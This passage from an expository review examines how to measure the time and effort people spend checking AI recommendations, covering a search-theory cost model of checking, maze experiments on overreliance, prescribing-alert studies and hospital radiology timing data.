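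Eye tracking helps when all the evidence is on one screen. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) explain in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that researchers usually measure how often and how long a person looks at a particular area. The method works best when the evidence has its own area, because a tracker may not be able to tell which of two adjacent numbers someone is reading. A glance is informative only if it comes when checking would make sense. A person can also look straight at a number without noticing that it contradicts the recommendation.

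Some experimenters add a delay to each check. Kohn and colleagues cite a study that imposed a 30-second penalty. This lets researchers test whether people check less when checking takes longer, but waiting takes no thought, so the penalty doesn't represent the effort of a real check well. The penalties for three checks also add 90 seconds to a person's decision time without adding any work, so the analyst should report times with and without the penalties.

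### Measuring effort

The best-known questionnaire for mental effort is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task they have just finished on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also choose which scale in each of the fifteen possible pairs contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale becomes its weight in the total score. Many researchers skip this step and average the six ratings.

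One score for a whole session can't show which part of the work was tiring. Averaging the scales also dilutes the result with irrelevant ones such as physical demand, which hardly changes when someone reads one more screen. The score is hardest to interpret when people skip checks. A pharmacist who accepts every dose without checking it will truthfully report little effort, and a hospital could mistake that for evidence that the doses are easy to check.

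Timing the questionnaire is also a problem. Kohn and colleagues point out that self-reports in general interrupt the task if collected during it and rely on memory if collected afterwards. They cite research in which a single question measured workload as accurately as far longer questionnaires. A hospital could therefore ask one question after each case in a sample and compare the workload reported for right and wrong recommendations.

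A secondary task measures effort without relying on people's own ratings. While reviewing doses, the pharmacist might press a key whenever she hears a tone. If she responds more slowly or misses more tones when checking a recommendation than when working alone, the check probably leaves her less spare attention. The researchers also need to know how quickly she responds when she has nothing else to do.

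The weakness is that the tones take up some of the attention they are meant to measure. They can lengthen her decisions, and if Lyell and Coiera are right about cognitive load, they may also make her more likely to skip checks. She may decide that the tones don't matter and ignore them when she is busy. It is therefore better to use the tones in separate sessions from those in which her decisions are timed.

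### Separating slow evidence from caution

A reviewer may be slow because the evidence is hard to take in, or because she wants more of it before deciding. The linear ballistic accumulator is a mathematical model that tries to tell these apart. It treats a choice as a race between the possible answers. Evidence for each answer builds up at a steady rate, and the person gives the answer that reaches a finishing line first. In its simplest form, for the winning answer,

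response time = (boundary − starting point) ÷ drift rate + non-decision time.

The drift rate is how fast evidence builds up. The boundary is how much evidence the person requires, and the non-decision time covers everything else, such as seeing the case and pressing the key. Starting points and drift rates vary from one decision to the next, so the same person sometimes takes longer over similar cases and sometimes gets them wrong.

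A low drift rate and a high boundary both slow people down, but they affect accuracy differently. When evidence for the right answer builds up slowly, the wrong answer is more likely to reach the boundary first. A higher boundary usually improves accuracy because an early lead for the wrong answer matters less. The model estimates both quantities from the full distribution of response times for right and wrong answers.

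If a reviewer is slow, a low drift rate would suggest that the display is confusing or that the recommendation conflicts with the evidence. A high boundary would mean that she is being careful, which the hospital may want. A long non-decision time would point to a problem like an awkward button, which neither training nor a more accurate recommendation would help with.

In Mahoney and Houpt's experiment, students who had to agree or disagree with the worse aid had an estimated drift rate of 0.66 on easy trials, compared with 0.70 without an aid, and a boundary of 799, compared with 739. If evidence starts at the midpoint of the model's range, the higher boundary alone would add about 86 milliseconds and the lower drift rate about 43, so greater caution would account for most of the delay. These estimates are shaky, because the model treated all 44 students as one person. It also put the non-decision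 time at almost zero, which can't be right because seeing a bar and pressing a key take time.

Strickland and colleagues had far more data per person, and their results suggest that the aid mainly affected the drift rate. It barely changed people's boundaries, but it slowed the build-up of evidence for whichever answer it had advised against, an effect they call inhibition. When the aid was right, inhibition slowed the build-up of evidence for the wrong answer, so people made fewer errors but were no faster. When the aid was wrong, inhibition affected the right answer instead, so correct responses were slower and less common.

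Caution seemed to matter more in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), which varied only the supposed source of the advice. Participants looked at X-rays and agreed or disagreed with advice about whether a bone was broken. They responded 90 milliseconds more slowly to advice attributed to an AI than to advice attributed to other participants, and 47 milliseconds more slowly than to advice attributed to radiologists. In the model of the first experiment, the delay came from a higher boundary for AI advice, with no difference in drift rate. The second experiment gave weaker support, and one of its four boundary comparisons leaned the other way. Neither experiment had an unaided condition, so the results can't show whether advice itself slowed people down.

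The accumulator model suits quick choices between a few options. It describes a four-minute dose calculation poorly, because the calculation is a series of searches and judgements rather than a single race. Fitting the model well also takes many decisions per person, and Strickland and colleagues collected 2,400 from each participant. For smaller studies, they suggest checking whether right advice raises accuracy while wrong advice lowers it and slows people down, which is the pattern inhibition produces.

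### Common faults

Some systems record a time only when the user clicks "accept". Suppose a pharmacist who needs four minutes per case alone accepts 16 of the software's doses, taking three minutes over each, and overrules four, taking nine minutes over each. Judging by the accepted cases alone, the software seems to save her a minute per case. Over all 20 cases, she averages 4.2 minutes, which is slower than working alone. A results table with fewer times than recommendations is a sign that the system didn't time the overruled cases.

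Unread recommendations also distort the average. If opening a recommendation saves a minute but pharmacists open only half of them, the average saving is thirty seconds. Dropping the unopened cases may distort the result more, because pharmacists could be ignoring the software on the cases they find easy. The main comparison should include every case the hospital assigned to the software, with the share of recommendations opened reported beside it. If decision times and errors look the same with the software as without it, even when the recommendation is wrong, that suggests nobody is reading the recommendations.

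Researchers can easily mistake a short decision time for efficiency. Kohn and colleagues note that researchers often treat fast decisions as a sign of trust, although a heavy workload can also make people follow a machine they distrust. Fast decisions may indicate too little checking when people spend no longer on wrong recommendations than on right ones and seldom reject the wrong ones.

People's own estimates of the time they saved are the least reliable figures. According to *Counting the Bandages*, software developers in a trial by the research organisation METR misjudged their own speed-up by about 40 percentage points. Studies that rely on such estimates usually report hours saved per week from a survey, without recording start and stop times or including a condition in which people work unaided.

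## Working out how much checking is worth

Once a hospital knows how long its checks take and how many errors they catch, it can work out which checks are worth making. A check is worthwhile when the loss it prevents on average is larger than the time it takes. Let *q* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong and *s* the chance that the check catches the error. Let *c* be the cost of an escaped error, *R* the cost of repairing one that somebody catches in time, and *V* the cost of the check, all in minutes. Then a person should check when

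*q* × *s* × (*c* − *R*) > *V*.

Catching an error saves *c* − *R* rather than the whole of *c*, because somebody still has to repair it.

In the pharmacist's case, the software gets one dose in twenty wrong, and redoing the calculation takes 4.5 minutes longer than accepting the dose on sight. If she catches nine in ten of the wrong doses, checking saves time overall when each error she catches saves more than 100 minutes (4.5 ÷ 0.05 ÷ 0.9). If the software shows the evidence, so that checking adds only one minute, the threshold falls to about 22 minutes.

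Putting a figure on *c* is the hard part. Converting a patient's injury into minutes is uncomfortable, and colleagues will disagree about the result, but a rough figure is often enough. If a wrong antibiotic dose keeps a patient in hospital for an extra day, that is far worse than losing 100 minutes, so on these numbers the pharmacist should check every dose.

The rule compares checking a recommendation with accepting it unchecked, and leaves out ignoring the software. The pharmacist can calculate a dose alone in four minutes, one minute less than the full check takes. The full check is therefore better than working alone only if comparing the two answers catches enough of her own mistakes to justify the extra minute.

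### How long to keep looking

Many checks can be shorter or longer, so a person also has to decide when to stop. *Counting the Bandages*, by the independent researcher Solomon Lijo, bases this decision on search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

Suppose an analyst is checking an AI draft that contains at most one serious error. If the error is there, she takes κ (kappa) minutes on average to find it. If she searches steadily with no idea where it might be, her chance of having found it after *V* minutes is

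*s* = 1 − exp(−*V*/κ).

When κ is 5, she finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen. Each minute is worth less than the one before, because by then she has probably found the error if there was one. Her expected cost is the time she spends checking plus the expected cost of repairing or missing an error:

*V* + *q*[*sR* + (1 − *s*)*c*].

At the start, each minute of checking saves *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ minutes on average. After *V* minutes this has shrunk by a factor of exp(−*V*/κ). She should stop when a further minute of checking saves only a minute, which gives

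best checking time = κ × ln(*q* ÷ threshold), where threshold = κ/(*c* − *R*).

If the error rate is below the threshold, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and she shouldn't check at all.

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to undo if it escapes. Checking is worthwhile if the error rate is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the machine errs 5% of the time, each minute of checking at first saves nearly six minutes. The checker should stop after about 8.9 minutes, when another minute of checking would save only one minute.

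### What a better machine changes

The table applies the formula to machines with different error rates, keeping the other figures the same.

| Error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Escaped errors per 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 min | 96% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 83% | 0.85 |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85 |
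| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.50 |

Replacing a machine that errs 20% of the time with one that errs 1% of the time saves the analyst fifteen minutes of checking per draft, but just as many errors escape, because her reduced checking exactly offsets the machine's improvement. Escaped errors start to fall only when the error rate drops below the threshold at which she stops checking. If an organisation buys a more accurate system and finds as many escaped errors as before, its staff may therefore be adjusting their effort sensibly.

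While the error rate is above the threshold, each tenfold fall in it cuts checking time by the same amount, about 11.5 minutes in this example. The last few percentage points of accuracy can therefore save as much time as all the earlier ones, if errors are serious enough to keep the threshold very low.

Making errors easier to find reduces the number that escape. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold halves, and so does the rate of escaped errors. With a 5% error rate, the best checking time also falls, from 8.9 minutes to 6.2. With a 1% error rate, it rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because checks that were barely worth making are now well worth the time. Staff at a hospital that makes checking easier could therefore slow down for a good reason.

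### The cost of trusting the machine too much

These results assume that the analyst knows the machine's error rate. Suppose it errs in 20% of drafts but she believes the figure is 2%. She then checks for 4.3 minutes instead of 15.8. She also spends less time on repairs because she finds fewer errors, so her working time falls by about 12 minutes per draft. But she misses 8.5 errors per 100 drafts instead of 0.85. At 600 minutes each, the extra errors add about 46 minutes per draft, which leaves a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

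If *m* is the factor by which she underestimates the error rate, the general formula for the loss is

κ × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*).

If she trusts the machine ten times too much, the formula applies only when the true error rate is above about 8.5%, which is ten times the threshold. At lower rates she doesn't check at all, and she loses less because there are fewer errors to miss. At a true error rate of 5%, she loses 15.6 minutes per draft.

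Trusting the machine ten times too little wastes only about 7 minutes, since the worst result is some unnecessary checking. Someone unsure of a machine's error rate should therefore assume it is on the high side.

Learning a machine's true error rate takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that it errs less than 0.85% of the time, an organisation would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. Staff who stop checking also stop collecting this evidence. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They learn how reliable the AI really is only when they verify, while unchecked use gives them a noisier and overly favourable impression. On these assumptions, someone who at first skips checks for good reasons could end up skipping them because they overestimate the AI's reliability.

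### The break-even cost of an error

An organisation that can't agree on the cost of an escaped error can turn the question round and ask how costly an error would have to be for the system to stop paying. Lijo calls this the break-even defect cost:

break-even error cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task.

If a system saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, it breaks even when each escaped error takes 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with. The system is worth using if an escaped error takes less than those ten hours. A system that slows people down but reduces errors is worth using only if an error takes longer to deal with than the break-even time. Health economists use the same kind of ratio when they divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings.

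Over twenty patients, the pharmacist who accepted every dose saved 70 minutes and let one wrong dose through. If she would have made no errors alone, she breaks even when avoiding one wrong dose is worth 70 minutes of her time. Few hospitals would let a wrong dose through to save that much time.

The calculation needs only measured times and an audit of the finished work in both conditions, not a theory of how people check. But the result is very sensitive to the error count. If the true number of extra errors in Lijo's example could be anywhere from one to five per 100 tasks, the break-even point could be anywhere from 1,800 minutes per error down to 360. A study large enough to measure a time saving may therefore be far too small to show whether the saving outweighs the extra errors.

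### Which results depend on the assumptions

The search model's formulas require more assumptions than the break-even cost does. They assume that a draft has at most one serious error, that the chance of finding it follows the exponential curve, and that repairs work. They also assume that the person sets her checking time in advance, reads the whole draft, and counts the cost of errors she misses even when somebody else bears it. The model has no false alarms, so it leaves out time spent investigating correct answers.

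The exponential curve is a poor fit if some errors are obvious and others are subtle, since the obvious ones turn up quickly and the rest take much longer. Lijo tried other curves and found that checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and that the rate of escaped errors was no longer constant. The 33.5-minute figure also depends on the curve. But for any curve, someone who trusts the machine too much never checks for longer or lets fewer errors through than someone who judges it correctly.

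The escape rate is also not quite constant if people stop checking at the first error they find. A more accurate machine would then leave slightly more errors in the finished work. When the machine errs 30% of the time, 0.60 errors per 100 drafts escape, compared with 0.84 when it errs 2% of the time.

Many checks also have an end, which the exponential curve doesn't allow for. Once the pharmacist has recalculated the dose and compared the answers, looking for longer gains her little. Lijo found this when he tested the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial briefs each containing nine figures. The instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours per missed error, so a full check was worthwhile when the error rate was above 4.5%. When told the true rate, the reviewer looked up either every figure or none in 96% of cases, and it switched from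 none to all at a rate between 2% and 5%. When it checked every figure, it missed no errors.

Over-trust had the predicted effect. When 30% of drafts contained an error but the reviewer's instructions gave the rate as 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. But this reviewer's instructions specified the effort of checking and the stakes of an error, whereas people have to judge both for themselves.

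### Testing the idea on people

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test on people, five experiments with 731 online workers. The experiments varied how much effort checking took and how much people gained from it. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Participants practised with feedback, then worked without it, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

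In the first experiment, 340 people saw either the AI's suggested exit alone or the exit with the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall. Half the participants solved easy mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), and the other half solved hard ones (50 by 50). The researchers predicted that the highlighted route would reduce overreliance only where it saved a lot of work.

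In the second experiment, another 170 people saw the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), and the comparison group was the people who had seen it highlighted. Following such a list takes nearly as much work as solving the maze. In the fourth experiment, 114 people worked on hard mazes, and each earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

The table gives the differences in overreliance, with 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. The differences are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points. A positive number means that people accepted more wrong suggestions in the first condition than in the second.

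| Mazes | First condition | Second condition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and easy | Medium, exit only | Easy, exit only | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Easy | Exit only | Highlighted route | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Medium | Exit only | Highlighted route | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Hard | Exit only | Highlighted route | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Medium | Written route | Highlighted route | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
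| Hard | Written route | Highlighted route | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Hard | 1-cent reward | 50-cent reward | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| Hard, with rewards | Exit only | Highlighted route | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

Most of the results fit the cost-benefit account. People accepted more wrong suggestions when the maze was harder to solve, and fewer when the route was easy to check or a correct answer paid more. Highlighting the route made a bigger difference than a fiftyfold increase in pay. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected highlighting to help on medium mazes too, but the evidence was inconclusive. They also found no sign that its effect on hard mazes depended on how much people enjoy demanding thought.

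The third, exploratory experiment made the AI's mistakes even more obvious. In one version, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Each person saw only about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate may not be zero. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people defer to machines regardless of what they see.

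In the fifth experiment, 76 people chose whether to solve a maze for 100 credits with only the suggested exit or for fewer credits with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the offer after each choice to measure how much pay people would give up for the explanation. People gave up 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents.

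The experiments have several weaknesses. The people who saw written routes joined later than those who saw highlighted ones, so assignment wasn't fully random. The researchers reported which suggestions people accepted, but not how long they took or what they checked, so the choice to skip a check can only be inferred from the errors. They had also started two earlier experiments with questions about Wikipedia passages, and stopped them when no large effect appeared. They think people could skim even the long passages, which made the "hard" task easy. That is plausible, but the published results still come from a task chosen after another had failed to show a large effect.

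Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) object in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that this measure also counts mistakes people would have made alone, because it has no unaided answers to compare with. This weakens the comparison between easy and medium mazes, because people make more mistakes on their own in larger mazes. It matters less for the comparisons between explanations, where people faced mazes of the same size.

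### Do the results carry over to other tasks?

Two later experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* support the account with different tasks. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Full explanations reduced overreliance the most and partial ones less, as expected if partial explanations leave people more to check.

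Casolin and colleagues tested other explanations on 274 people. Some highlighted the features behind the AI's answer, some showed similar examples, and some did both. None improved on advice without an explanation, and the versions with examples made people more likely to follow wrong advice. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues report that feature-based explanations reduced overreliance on the AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones, the reverse of the maze result.

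The conflict probably arises because the explanations show different things. Anyone can see that a route goes through a wall, even in a maze they couldn't solve. A feature-based explanation shows which parts of a case influenced the machine, but only someone who already has a good idea of the answer can tell whether those were the right parts. On hard cases, checking with such an explanation takes about as much effort as checking without one. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos notes that developers have few explanation techniques that make checking much less work than doing the task by hand.

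### Overreliance as a rational choice

If people weigh the cost of checking against its benefits, they may follow a machine that they know to be less accurate than they are. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple rule. A person who cares about both accuracy and effort will accept the machine's answer when

machine's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − (effort ÷ stakes),

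where the stakes are the reward for being right plus the penalty for being wrong. Suppose a worker is right 95% of the time, solving a case costs her four minutes, and the difference between right and wrong is worth 20 minutes to her. She does best by accepting any machine that is right at least 75% of the time. Nothing is wrong with her reasoning or her beliefs. By the standard of accuracy she relies on the machine too much, and only lower effort or higher stakes would change her mind.

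Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses as a remedy for overreliance on 180 people, who classified 30 distorted images with AI advice. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more for every image they solved correctly without accepting the advice. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving an image themselves, but only when the AI's confidence was low. This low-confidence bonus reduced overreliance and improved results. People offered the bonus on every image sacrificed accuracy to earn it, since it rewarded them for rejecting advice even when the AI was likely to be right.

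The rule uses the worker's own stakes, but her employer's may be much higher. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Lingxiao Huang, Wenyang Xiao and Nisheeth Vishnoi model a worker who chooses whether to give a task to a machine and how hard to check the result. In their main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the machine 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, who counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a loss.

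Suppose a worker is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile. Doing the task herself takes 2 units of effort and succeeds 75% of the time, while the machine is right 65% of the time. If she hands the task to the machine, she loses 1.4 units from lower accuracy and saves 2 in effort, so she gains 0.6. Her employer loses 2.6 units from lower accuracy and gains 0.6 from the saved effort, a net loss of 2. If the machine were right only 55% of the time, handing over the task would lose her 2.8 units, so she would do it herself. Improving the machine's accuracy from 55% to 65% therefore lowers the success rate from 75% to 65%.

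In the basic model, such changes are sudden because a worker who gains from handing over one task gains from handing over all of them. A small improvement in the machine can therefore move her from doing every task herself to doing none. When Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi add a larger penalty for each additional task she delegates, the switch becomes gradual. The losses occur even when everyone's beliefs are correct, though overestimating the machine makes them more widespread.

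The paper illustrates the model with data from a clinician who read 38 cases with and without AI. With AI, the clinician took 117 seconds per case instead of 173, and got 15 cases entirely right instead of 17. At face value, the AI saves time overall only if dealing with a wrong reading takes less than about 18 minutes, although a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) find in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that advice can lower the quality of decisions even without a conflict of interest over the outcome. In their model, a person receives advice, decides how much more evidence to gather, and then acts. They measure the quality of the final decision without subtracting the effort spent reaching it. Advice never makes decisions worse on average when there are only two possibilities, such as a bone being broken or not, but it can when there are three or more.

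In one example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. The treatment helps a great deal if the illness is severe and a little if it is mild, but does harm if the patient has a third condition. Without advice, the doctor is unsure enough to order tests. Advice can make her confident enough to skip them, which may harm her decisions more than the advice improves them. She skips the tests because the effort she saves outweighs any loss to her from worse decisions, but the patient doesn't share that saving and may be worse off.

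### Overreliance as a bias

On the rival account, people follow machines because of mental shortcuts that they would reject on reflection. The evidence that best fits this account is of people acting against their own interests. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people followed AI advice that contradicted clear evidence, to their own and others' disadvantage. A person who already has the evidence saves little effort by ignoring it, so a wish to save effort does not easily explain this behavior.

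The same difficulty arises in Manzey and colleagues' life-support simulation, where many of the people who followed a wrong diagnosis had already spent the time needed to check it. A defender of the rational account can reply that taking in a reading also requires effort, and that people were conserving attention. That may be true, but if any lapse can count as saved effort, no result could contradict the account. Testing it requires a measure of effort that doesn't depend on whether people made the error.

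Some evidence for bias is weaker than it looks because laboratory stakes are so low. A student who follows a faulty aid in a simulated cockpit harms no one, so it may be reasonable for her to check little. Long series of decisions may also produce the complacency that researchers report. Zhang, Tong and colleagues raise this possibility in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, pointing out that typical studies use such series, unlike many real situations.

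The maze experiments show that effort and rewards affect overreliance, so it can't be entirely a fixed habit, but they don't show that people check the right amount. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted only whether overreliance would rise or fall in each case, and even a strongly biased person might check somewhat more when they earn 50 cents for a correct answer. In a stricter test, researchers would tell people the error rate, set the cost of a check and of a missed error, and compare how much people check with the amount that minimises the total cost. Lijo has run this kind of test only with AI reviewers.

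The two accounts also predict different effects from training. A reminder to verify doesn't make checking easier or errors more serious, so on the rational account it should do little, and Skitka's on-screen prompts indeed had no effect. Teaching the students about automation bias didn't change the effort of checking either, but it did reduce their commission errors. The explanation may have made them expect more errors from the aid, which would fit the rational account, or it may have interrupted a habit, and Skitka's results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

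## Evidence from prescriptions and medical scans

A drug alert is one of the easiest recommendations to check, because it is only a line or two long and a standard drug reference usually shows whether it is right. Software that reads medical scans also gives brief recommendations, often just a mark on the image, and specialists or later tests can often show whether the mark was correct. Researchers in both fields can therefore count errors and time decisions, although few studies do both well.

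### Wrong alerts in prescribing

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each patient had a list of three or eight medicines, and the students had to prescribe all of them except one that was too dangerous for that patient. The software gave the students easy access to a drug reference. The researchers told them that the software's alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and instructed them to double-check every time and trust the reference if it contradicted an alert.

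Each student prescribed for three patients without alerts, three with right alerts and three with wrong ones. In the wrong-alert cases, the software gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. Students made an omission error if they prescribed the dangerous medicine and a commission error if they left out the safe one. In some of the three-medicine cases, the software also interrupted students with a dose calculation. The table shows the share of students who made each error.

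| Case | Omission: no alerts | Omission: right alerts | Omission: wrong alerts | Commission: no alerts | Commission: wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three medicines | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Three medicines, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Eight medicines | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

The paper describes the first row as 33.3% more omission errors with wrong alerts, but the difference is 33.3 percentage points. The number of students who missed the dangerous medicine rose by 73%. Nearly half missed it without any software, so automation bias accounts for only part of the 79.2% who missed it with wrong alerts.

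Across all the cases, correct alerts prevented about 41 omission errors per 100, while wrong alerts added about 29 omission errors and 57 commission errors. If both kinds of error matter equally, the software reduces errors overall when it is right in more than about two cases in three. That threshold holds only where every list contains a dangerous medicine. On an ordinary ward most lists don't, so correct alerts would prevent fewer errors.

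Neither the interruption nor the longer list significantly changed the amount of automation bias. This fits poorly with Lyell and Coiera's suggestion that people are more prone to the bias when checking is complex. Perhaps even the short list was demanding enough to produce the full bias.

### The time saved by not looking

The software had also logged when students opened the drug reference. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used these logs to calculate the share of time on each case that students spent reading the reference, excluding interrupted cases. The average was 34% without alerts, 26.6% with incorrect alerts and 18.2% with correct ones.

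Students who made errors spent a smaller share of their time reading the reference. The share was 24.7% for those who missed the dangerous medicine and 28.4% for those who caught it. Among students given wrong alerts, it was 23.6% for those who left out the safe medicine and 29.7% for those who made no error.

The paper doesn't give total times for each condition, but we can roughly estimate the time saved from the share spent reading the reference. Suppose everything except reading the reference takes 110 seconds. The whole case then takes 167 seconds without alerts, 134 with right alerts and 150 with wrong ones. On this assumption, alerts save a student about half a minute when they are right and 17 seconds when they are wrong, all from reading less. The true saving is probably smaller, because students also had to read and answer the alerts, which would lower the reference's share of the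 total even if they read it for just as long.

According to the logs, students looked up the dangerous medicine about as often with correct alerts as with no alerts. Significantly fewer looked it up with wrong alerts, which didn't mention it. The alerts apparently drew attention to the medicines they named and away from the others.

Of the students who looked up the medicine in a false alert, 45.9% still left it out, although the reference contradicted the alert. Some people in the life-support simulation also had the evidence on screen and didn't use it.

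The drop in reading is fairly good evidence that alerts discourage checking, because every student worked both with and without them. The link between reading and errors is weaker evidence, since careful students may both read more and make fewer mistakes. The shares also leave out the roughly one-third of cases in which students never opened the reference, and a software fault lost the timing of many others. The students had no deadline and no other patients waiting. Experienced doctors already know many of the answers, so they may need only a short look, or none.

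### Two reviews of scan-reading times

Studies of medical scans measure the time taken for the whole decision more often than studies of prescriptions do. Two 2024 reviews of these scan studies reached apparently conflicting conclusions. *Impact of human and artificial intelligence collaboration on workload reduction* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 studies and found that showing AI results during the reading cut reading time by 27.2% (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 36.2%). Readers also detected 12% more disease, in relative terms, without raising more false alarms.

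In *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024) included only studies from routine care, not laboratory experiments. Of the 33 studies that measured time, 22 (67%) reported a reduction, which was statistically significant in 13. But when they pooled the studies that were similar enough to combine, they found no significant effect. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means that people were faster with AI.

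| What the studies timed | Studies | Pooled difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a CT scan | 4 | −0.60 (−2.02 to 0.82) |
| Carrying out a colonoscopy | 5 | −0.04 (−0.76 to 0.67) |
| From scan to finished report, for suspected brain bleeds | 3 | 0.03 (−0.50 to 0.56) |

The reviews are compatible because the intervals in the table are very wide. If reading times have a standard deviation of two minutes, the CT result means doctors were 72 seconds faster with AI, but the true effect could range from four minutes faster to more than a minute and a half slower. A 27% cut falls well within that range, and four studies that disagree with one another can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

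The reviews also measured different things. AI may highlight growths during a colonoscopy, but the doctor still has to draw the camera back through the whole colon. The time from scan to finished report can be mostly waiting. In three of the 33 studies, doctors finished their normal reading before they saw the AI's results, so the AI could only add time, and it added between 22 and 33 seconds.

The finding that work was faster in 22 of 33 studies is weak evidence, because a ten-second saving counts the same as a twelve-minute one. Seventeen of the 33 didn't explain how they obtained their times. Of all 48 studies in the review, 25 had declared or potential conflicts of interest, and only one of the 45 non-randomised studies had a low risk of bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues also warn that their studies were uneven in quality and varied widely in results.

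The most consistent time savings in Wenderott and colleagues' list came from radiotherapy, where clinicians outline organs on a scan before treatment. When software drew the outlines and clinicians corrected them, average or median times fell from 27 minutes to 15 in one study, from 40 to 28 in another and from 25 to about 12 in a third. Checking the outlines is much quicker than drawing them by hand because a specialist can see on the scan where a line does not follow the organ's edge. Mazes with a highlighted route were likewise much quicker to check than to solve.

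### Hospital records from Rotterdam and Beijing

Larger studies have since used hospitals' own logs. At Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, Jasika Paramasamy and colleagues compared 19,190 chest CT scans from the year before the hospital introduced AI with 20,133 from the year after. The software finds and measures nodules, small spots in the lung that are occasionally cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time*, the median time from opening a scan to authorising the report fell 14.6%, from 21.3 minutes to 18.2, but rose 7.1% for scans from the emergency department.

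*Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* (Hall, 2026) reports that chest specialists became 25% faster and general radiologists only 2.6% faster. Scans ordered by lung and chest-cancer doctors took about four minutes less. The researchers suggest that AI helps most when the scan is meant to find nodules. This could also explain the emergency result, since a doctor looking for a blood clot may gain nothing from a marked nodule but still has to deal with it.

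The explanation fits less well with the largest saving, on scans synchronised with the heartbeat, because doctors usually order them to examine the heart or the aorta. The median time for these scans fell from 28.5 minutes to 16.8. Something other than the AI may have changed between 2021 and 2024, which a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out. The times also include interruptions, and the researchers didn't assess whether the reports were accurate.

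They estimated that the hospital would save about half a full-time radiologist's work per year. Saving 3.1 minutes on each of 20,000 scans would indeed free about 1,030 hours. But 3.1 minutes is the difference between two medians, and the total time saved depends on the difference between the means.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals, where junior radiologists could use AI to find nodules on chest scans but not on scans of other body parts. The researchers subtracted the change in drafting time on the other scans from the change on chest scans, so anything that slowed all the reports equally, such as a busy season, would cancel out.

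At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, chest reports became 0.70 minutes faster relative to other reports in the first year with AI, and 2.66 minutes faster by the second (95% interval 1.96 to 3.35). At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, they became 0.90 minutes slower in the first year, though this could be chance, and the study has no second-year figures there. The two hospitals' combined data showed a statistically significant slowdown of 0.86 minutes.

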